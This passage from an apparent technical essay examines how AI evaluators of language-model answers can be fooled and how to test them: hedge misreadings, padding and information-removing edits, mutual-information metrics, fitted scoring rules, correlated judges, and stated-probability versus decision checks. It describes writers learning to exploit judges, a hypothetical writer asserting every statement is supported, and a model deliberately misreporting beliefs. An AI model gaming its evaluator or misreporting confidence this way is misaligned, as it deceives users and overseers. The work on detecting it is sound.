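| The evaluator's own opinion | Attaches one hedge to claims the evaluator believes and to claims it doubts | The evaluator reads the hedge as a higher probability for the claims it believes |
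| Use of the reference | Swaps the reference answer for a different one | The verdicts don't change to match |
| Empty edits | Rewrites or pads answers without adding information | The score rises |
| Effect of training | Compares the evaluator's and the audience's readings of the writer's answers before and after training | The gap grows |

To test coverage, the tester should get claims from people who know the subject and haven't seen the evaluator's list. A doctor might say that a note on the man with the cough must get his penicillin allergy right. The tester then submits three versions of the note, which state, deny and omit the allergy. If all three get the same score, the evaluator isn't taking the allergy into account.

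A test should compare the evaluator's readings with people's readings one phrase at a time, because errors can cancel out in an average. An evaluator that reads one phrase 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low has an average error of zero, but a writer can exploit both errors. People also differ in how they read a phrase. If their readings have a standard deviation of 0.15, it takes about 100 readers to estimate the average to within 0.03.

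Readers in the test must not be taught the evaluator's definitions of hedges first. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which the researchers trained a model on a different list of hedges, including "doubtful" and "good chance", and put matching examples in the evaluator's prompt. The model scored 0.80 for faithfulness, compared with 0.78 for the original list. This shows that the model can learn either list, but not that readers understand the words as either list defines them.

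The tester can also measure how strongly the evaluator's opinion affects its reading by attaching the same hedge to different claims. The tester first asks the evaluator, in a separate query, how likely each claim is. Suppose the evaluator then reads "probably" as 0.78 for a claim it puts at 0.9, and as 0.46 for a claim it puts at 0.1. The readings differ by 0.32 and the opinions by 0.8, so the evaluator's opinion has a weight of 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. People let context affect their readings too, so the tester should compare the difference in the evaluator's readings with the difference in the audience's readings of the same claims.

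A test should pair each swapped reference with one answer that matches it and one that doesn't, because a judge that rejects everything would otherwise seem to pass. GPT-5 nearly passed this check, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets Lee and colleagues used. The swaps should also resemble real mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at following absurd references on science questions, but it reduced the loss from plausible ones on all four datasets. On PopQA, that loss fell from 10.9 points to 2.3.

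To check the effect of training, the tester can score the same answers twice with the same rule, once using the evaluator's readings and once using the audience's. In the earlier example, when a writer with a belief of 0.80 switched from "fairly sure" to "certain", its expected score rose from 0.80 to 0.8375 under the evaluator's readings but fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 under the doctor's. A rise in the first score with a fall in the second is the clearest sign that the writer is learning the evaluator's mistakes.

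Lyu and colleagues provide a model for such a test. Every ten training steps, they used their hidden checker to count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. They measured the rise from step 0 so that they wouldn't attribute the judge's initial mistakes to the writer's training. They also trained a writer against a deliberately broken judge to confirm that the test could detect exploitation, which it did from step 150. In a test of honesty, human readers would replace the checker for at least a sample of answers.

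### Removing information and inflating the score

Xu and colleagues made the most systematic study of edited answers. They call an evaluator statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings. They call it strategically aligned if the score falls when an edit removes information and doesn't rise when an edit adds none. Both conditions are necessary. An evaluator that gave every answer five out of ten would meet the second, but it would never penalise a missing fact.

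The study used seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four included human ratings of each text. To remove information, the researchers deleted every other sentence, had a model fill the gaps, compressed the text to about a tenth of its length, reversed its verdict, or swapped in a response to a different task. They also had a model write a new text from very little material, such as a paper's abstract or the opening of a news story. To inflate the score, they rephrased the text, added filler, or made its claims more favourable, more unfavourable, more hedged or more extreme.

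Not every edit suited every dataset, which left 37 tests with edits that removed information and 30 with edits meant to inflate the score. An evaluator failed a removal test if its average score didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, and failed an inflation test if its average score rose by a significant amount.

| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest of four datasets | Removal tests failed, of 37 | Inflation tests failed, of 30 |
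|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, direct judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM, which measures how well the answer predicts the reference text | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, which compares whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
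| New statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The direct judges agreed best with people but were the easiest to manipulate. The statement-level metric did best on both kinds of edit, but it correlated less with human ratings than the best direct judge did on every dataset. On the summaries, its correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the verdicts for this metric but failed 20 inflation tests when it judged directly, so the robustness comes from the design rather than the model.

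Some of the judges' failures were small. For example, rephrasing conference reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by a quarter of a standard deviation. The rephrasing prompt allowed the model to reorganise the review, and a clearer review may deserve a slightly better mark even if it contains no new facts.

The direct judges also rewarded thin reports. On MedAESQA, a set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from minimal context 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5 mini scored them 1.01 higher. This result is hard to interpret because a writer ordinarily gets only a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the thin answers, and some of them may have been better than the originals.

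The peer reviews are a cleaner test, since nobody can review a paper properly from its abstract alone. For papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored reviews based only on the abstract about the same as the original reviews, while the statement-level metric scored them significantly lower.

TVD-MI's results show why an inflation test isn't enough by itself. Its model classifies whether two texts describe the same item. On two of the three peer-review datasets, reversing a review's verdict from positive to negative had almost no effect on the score, because the reversed review still describes the same paper.

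### A score based on shared information

The statement-level metric doesn't ask a model how good an answer is. It estimates how much the answer and the reference have in common beyond what chance would produce, a quantity called mutual information. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a case produces the answer x and the reference y, and let p(x) and p(y) be the probabilities of each separately. The version of mutual information that the metric estimates is

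I = ½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|,

where the sum runs over every pair of answer and reference. If an answer is no help in predicting the reference, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y) and I is zero.

Suppose half of all references give pneumonia and half give a clot. A writer's diagnoses are also evenly split, and they match the reference 80% of the time. The two matching pairs then each have probability 0.4, and the two mismatched pairs each have probability 0.1. If the texts were unrelated, each pair would have probability 0.25. Each of the four differences is 0.15, so I is 0.3. If the writer switches a random quarter of its diagnoses, the match rate drops to 65% and I drops to 0.15.

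Processing an answer can't increase its mutual information with a reference unless the processing draws on something else that is related to the reference. This rule is called the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, let K(x′|x) be the probability that an edit turns the answer x into x′. Then

p(x′, y) − p(x′)p(y) = Σ K(x′|x) [p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)],

where the sum runs over the original answers x. The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities K(x′|x) add up to 1 over all the edited answers x′. Adding up the absolute differences for the edited answers therefore gives at most the total for the originals.

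The rule doesn't cover an edit that adds new knowledge. For example, a language model that rephrases a medical note may correct a mistake or add a fact, and the note then contains more information about the reference than before.

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so Xu and colleagues estimate mutual information with a comparison. A model splits the reference into statements and decides whether the answer supports each one. It does the same with references for other tasks of the same kind. The score is the share of supported statements in the matching reference minus the share in the other references.

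Suppose the note on the man with the cough supports eight of the ten statements in his own reference and one of the ten in another patient's. Its score is the difference, 0.7. Adding "return if symptoms get worse" does little for the score if most references include that advice, because it raises both shares.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, developed TVD-MI, the forerunner that compares whole texts. They tested it by making four surface edits to summaries of Reddit posts, such as changing letter case and adding strings of the letter X. The average score rose by 0.03 to 0.11 after each edit, although the smallest rise could be due to chance. Two of the edits inserted short codes computed from the context, which can make texts about the same post easier to match without making them more useful. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test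 writers who deliberately add as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not it helps the reader.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, whereas a writer receives an estimate. Let I and S be the true information and the average score for the original answers, and I′ and S′ the same quantities for the edited ones. If the estimate is within ε of the truth in both cases, then

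S′ ≤ I′ + ε ≤ I + ε ≤ S + 2ε.

The middle step is the data-processing inequality, and the other two use the error bound. If ε is 0.05, no edit of this kind can raise the average score by more than 0.10. An edit that removes more than 2ε of true information must lower the average score.

The weak point is ε, which has to bound the error for every edit a writer might make. A tester can measure the error on ordinary answers, but the evaluator may respond very differently to garbled text or to instructions aimed at it, and training can lead the writer to produce such text.

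Xu and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the statement-level metric's average score can't exceed the true mutual information, even if the model's decisions about support are wrong. Therefore S′ ≤ I′ ≤ I, so an edit can raise the score by at most I − S, the amount by which the metric undervalues the original answers. This limit holds however the model handles strange text.

I − S may be large, because a detailed answer usually makes it obvious which case it concerns, and this puts I close to its maximum of 1. If the original answers score 0.5, the theorem still allows an edit to gain almost 0.5. For example, a writer might name the patient and assert that every statement about him is supported. If the model believed this, the score would approach 1. The experiments used a fixed set of edits and never let a writer search for a better one, so the zero failures in 30 tests are evidence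 about those edits only.

### Informative answers can still be dishonest

Mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the writer in the example swapped "pneumonia" and "clot" in every answer, its diagnoses would match the reference only 20% of the time, but the mutual information I would still be 0.3, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. Similarly, a writer that always says "certain" when it believes a claim at 0.8 and "likely" when it believes one at 0.6 distinguishes the two levels perfectly but misleads everyone who takes its words literally.

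The statement-level metric would catch the swapped diagnoses, because its model reads the words when it decides whether an answer supports a statement. It is much less likely to catch the exaggeration, because the model can only decide whether the answer supports a statement, not how strongly. On LFQA-E, a set of long answers, making every claim noncommittal changed the average score by 0.00 standard deviations, and making every claim as strong as possible changed it by −0.01. These results are acceptable for a measure of informativeness, but a test of honest probabilities has to detect changes in confidence, and this metric barely does.

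The direct judges didn't treat confidence sensibly either. On the same answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 0.30 standard deviations higher when the claims became noncommittal and 0.18 higher when they became extreme. Ordinary rephrasing didn't raise its scores significantly.

The metric also fails to penalize false claims that no reference mentions, because it scores only the statements in the references. The metric can help detect padding and missing facts, but the system still needs a proper scoring rule, with readings of confidence, to reward honest probabilities.

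### Fitting a proper rule to human marks

Lu and colleagues try to make a scoring rule that is proper and also agrees with instructors' marks as well as direct judges do. For each claim on its list, their Aligned Scoring Rule uses six numbers: the scores for "yes", "no" and silence if the claim is true, and the same three if it is false. A program chooses the numbers for all the claims together to minimize the average squared difference between the total score and the instructor's mark.

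The program must ensure that a student who knows the truth about a claim can't score higher by reporting anything else, and that a student who knows only the prior can't expect to score higher by answering than by staying silent. These two constraints are linear in the six numbers, and the program minimises a sum of squares, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is also a global minimum.

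The fitted rule's scores had an average squared difference of 1.73 from the instructor's marks, which were out of ten. Giving every review the same average mark would produce 3.74, and the unfitted V-shaped average produced 9.54. That last figure somewhat exaggerates the fitted rule's advantage, because nobody had adjusted the V-shaped scores to the instructor's scale. The method worked almost as well when a Gemini model supplied the marks, with a difference of 2.00. Overfitting is a risk, because with 10 to 12 claims the program has 60 to 72 numbers to choose for each assignment, and each assignment had only about 23 reviews.

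The fitted rule inherits the reader's errors because the constraints apply to the readings rather than the student's words. The prompt tells the model to record an opinion as positive or negative even if the review only partially supports it. "The base case is probably fine" is therefore recorded the same way as "the base case is correct", so no choice of scores can distinguish them.

Fitting can also build the evaluator's misreadings into the rule. Suppose the evaluator often overlooks what short reviews say about a claim and records silence, while instructors give short reviews low marks. The program will then lower the score for silence as far as the constraints allow, which also lowers the scores of students who honestly have nothing to say about the claim.

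### Other repairs and their limits

Asking the writer to state its confidence in numbers prevents most misreadings of hedges. The evaluator can still miss claims or misjudge them, and the audience may still rely on the prose around the numbers. The evaluator also still has to interpret that prose to notice when it contradicts a number.

If the system keeps hedges, a developer can recalibrate the evaluator to the audience by collecting readings from both and fitting a curve that converts the evaluator's readings into the audience's. In the "fairly sure" and "certain" example, the curve would turn 0.60 into 0.80 and 0.85 into 0.99, and the honest phrase would score best again. But a curve can't separate phrases that the evaluator reads alike. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested read "possible" much like "even chance", while people take it to mean something less likely. Correcting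 that takes a separate adjustment for each phrase, and a writer may find phrases that nobody has measured.

Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses with a known better one. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

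n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges, which were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

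Errors in the benchmark could explain part of the correlation among the strongest models, since accurate judges all appear wrong wherever the label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with an apparent accuracy of 92% and independent real errors would still show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few wrong labels would affect it much less.

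Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the independent evidence from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. Neither kind of group would correct a misreading that nearly all models share, such as taking "possible" to mean too high a probability.

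Some repairs are easy and worth making even though each solves only one problem. If the evaluator reads the answer before it sees the reference, the reference can't influence the reading, but the evaluator can still misread a hedge. Correcting scores for known error rates works only as long as the writer's wording doesn't change those rates. Blocking a known exploit leaves the others open. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern a writer was most likely to exploit, the writer exploited a different one.

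Fresh human readers give the most direct evidence of what the audience understands, and they can also show how people act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to answers and measured how often people accepted the answers. When only wrong answers were hedged, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. In another version, which mistakenly hedged some correct answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 87% to 49%. An evaluator that rewards hedging everywhere could therefore lead people to accept fewer correct answers, even if it reads every hedge as people do.

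Human readers can report what an answer conveys to them, but they may not know whether it is true. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training the model made people accept more of its wrong answers. Readers are also too slow and expensive to score every answer in training. A model trained to imitate them is a new evaluator and needs the same checks.

### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

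The checks so far can show that the evaluator reads "70%" as 0.70, but not that the writer believes the probability is 0.70. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a way to test for that belief by comparing a model's stated probabilities with its decisions.

The researchers gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to decide whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability summarises all the model's information about whether the patient is ill, the decision should add no further information about that.

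Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Of those 40, 18 (45%) have it, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60, so the model's diagnoses contain information that is missing from its stated probabilities.

The test covered four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations showed such a dependence. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for the much weaker Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the dependence. This is expected, because changing every 30% to 28%, for example, still leaves patients with different risks under the same number.

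A second condition is that decisions should shift towards diagnosing the disease as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, six were inconclusive, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, violated it. Telling the models they would be scored by squared error changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more.

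A tester could apply the same method to prose by using the evaluator's reading in place of the stated probability. A failure could mean that the writer left something out or that the evaluator misread the text, so the tester would need to check the readings first. Passing wouldn't prove honesty, because a model that believed 70% but deliberately reported 30%, and made its decisions as if it believed 30%, would pass both parts.
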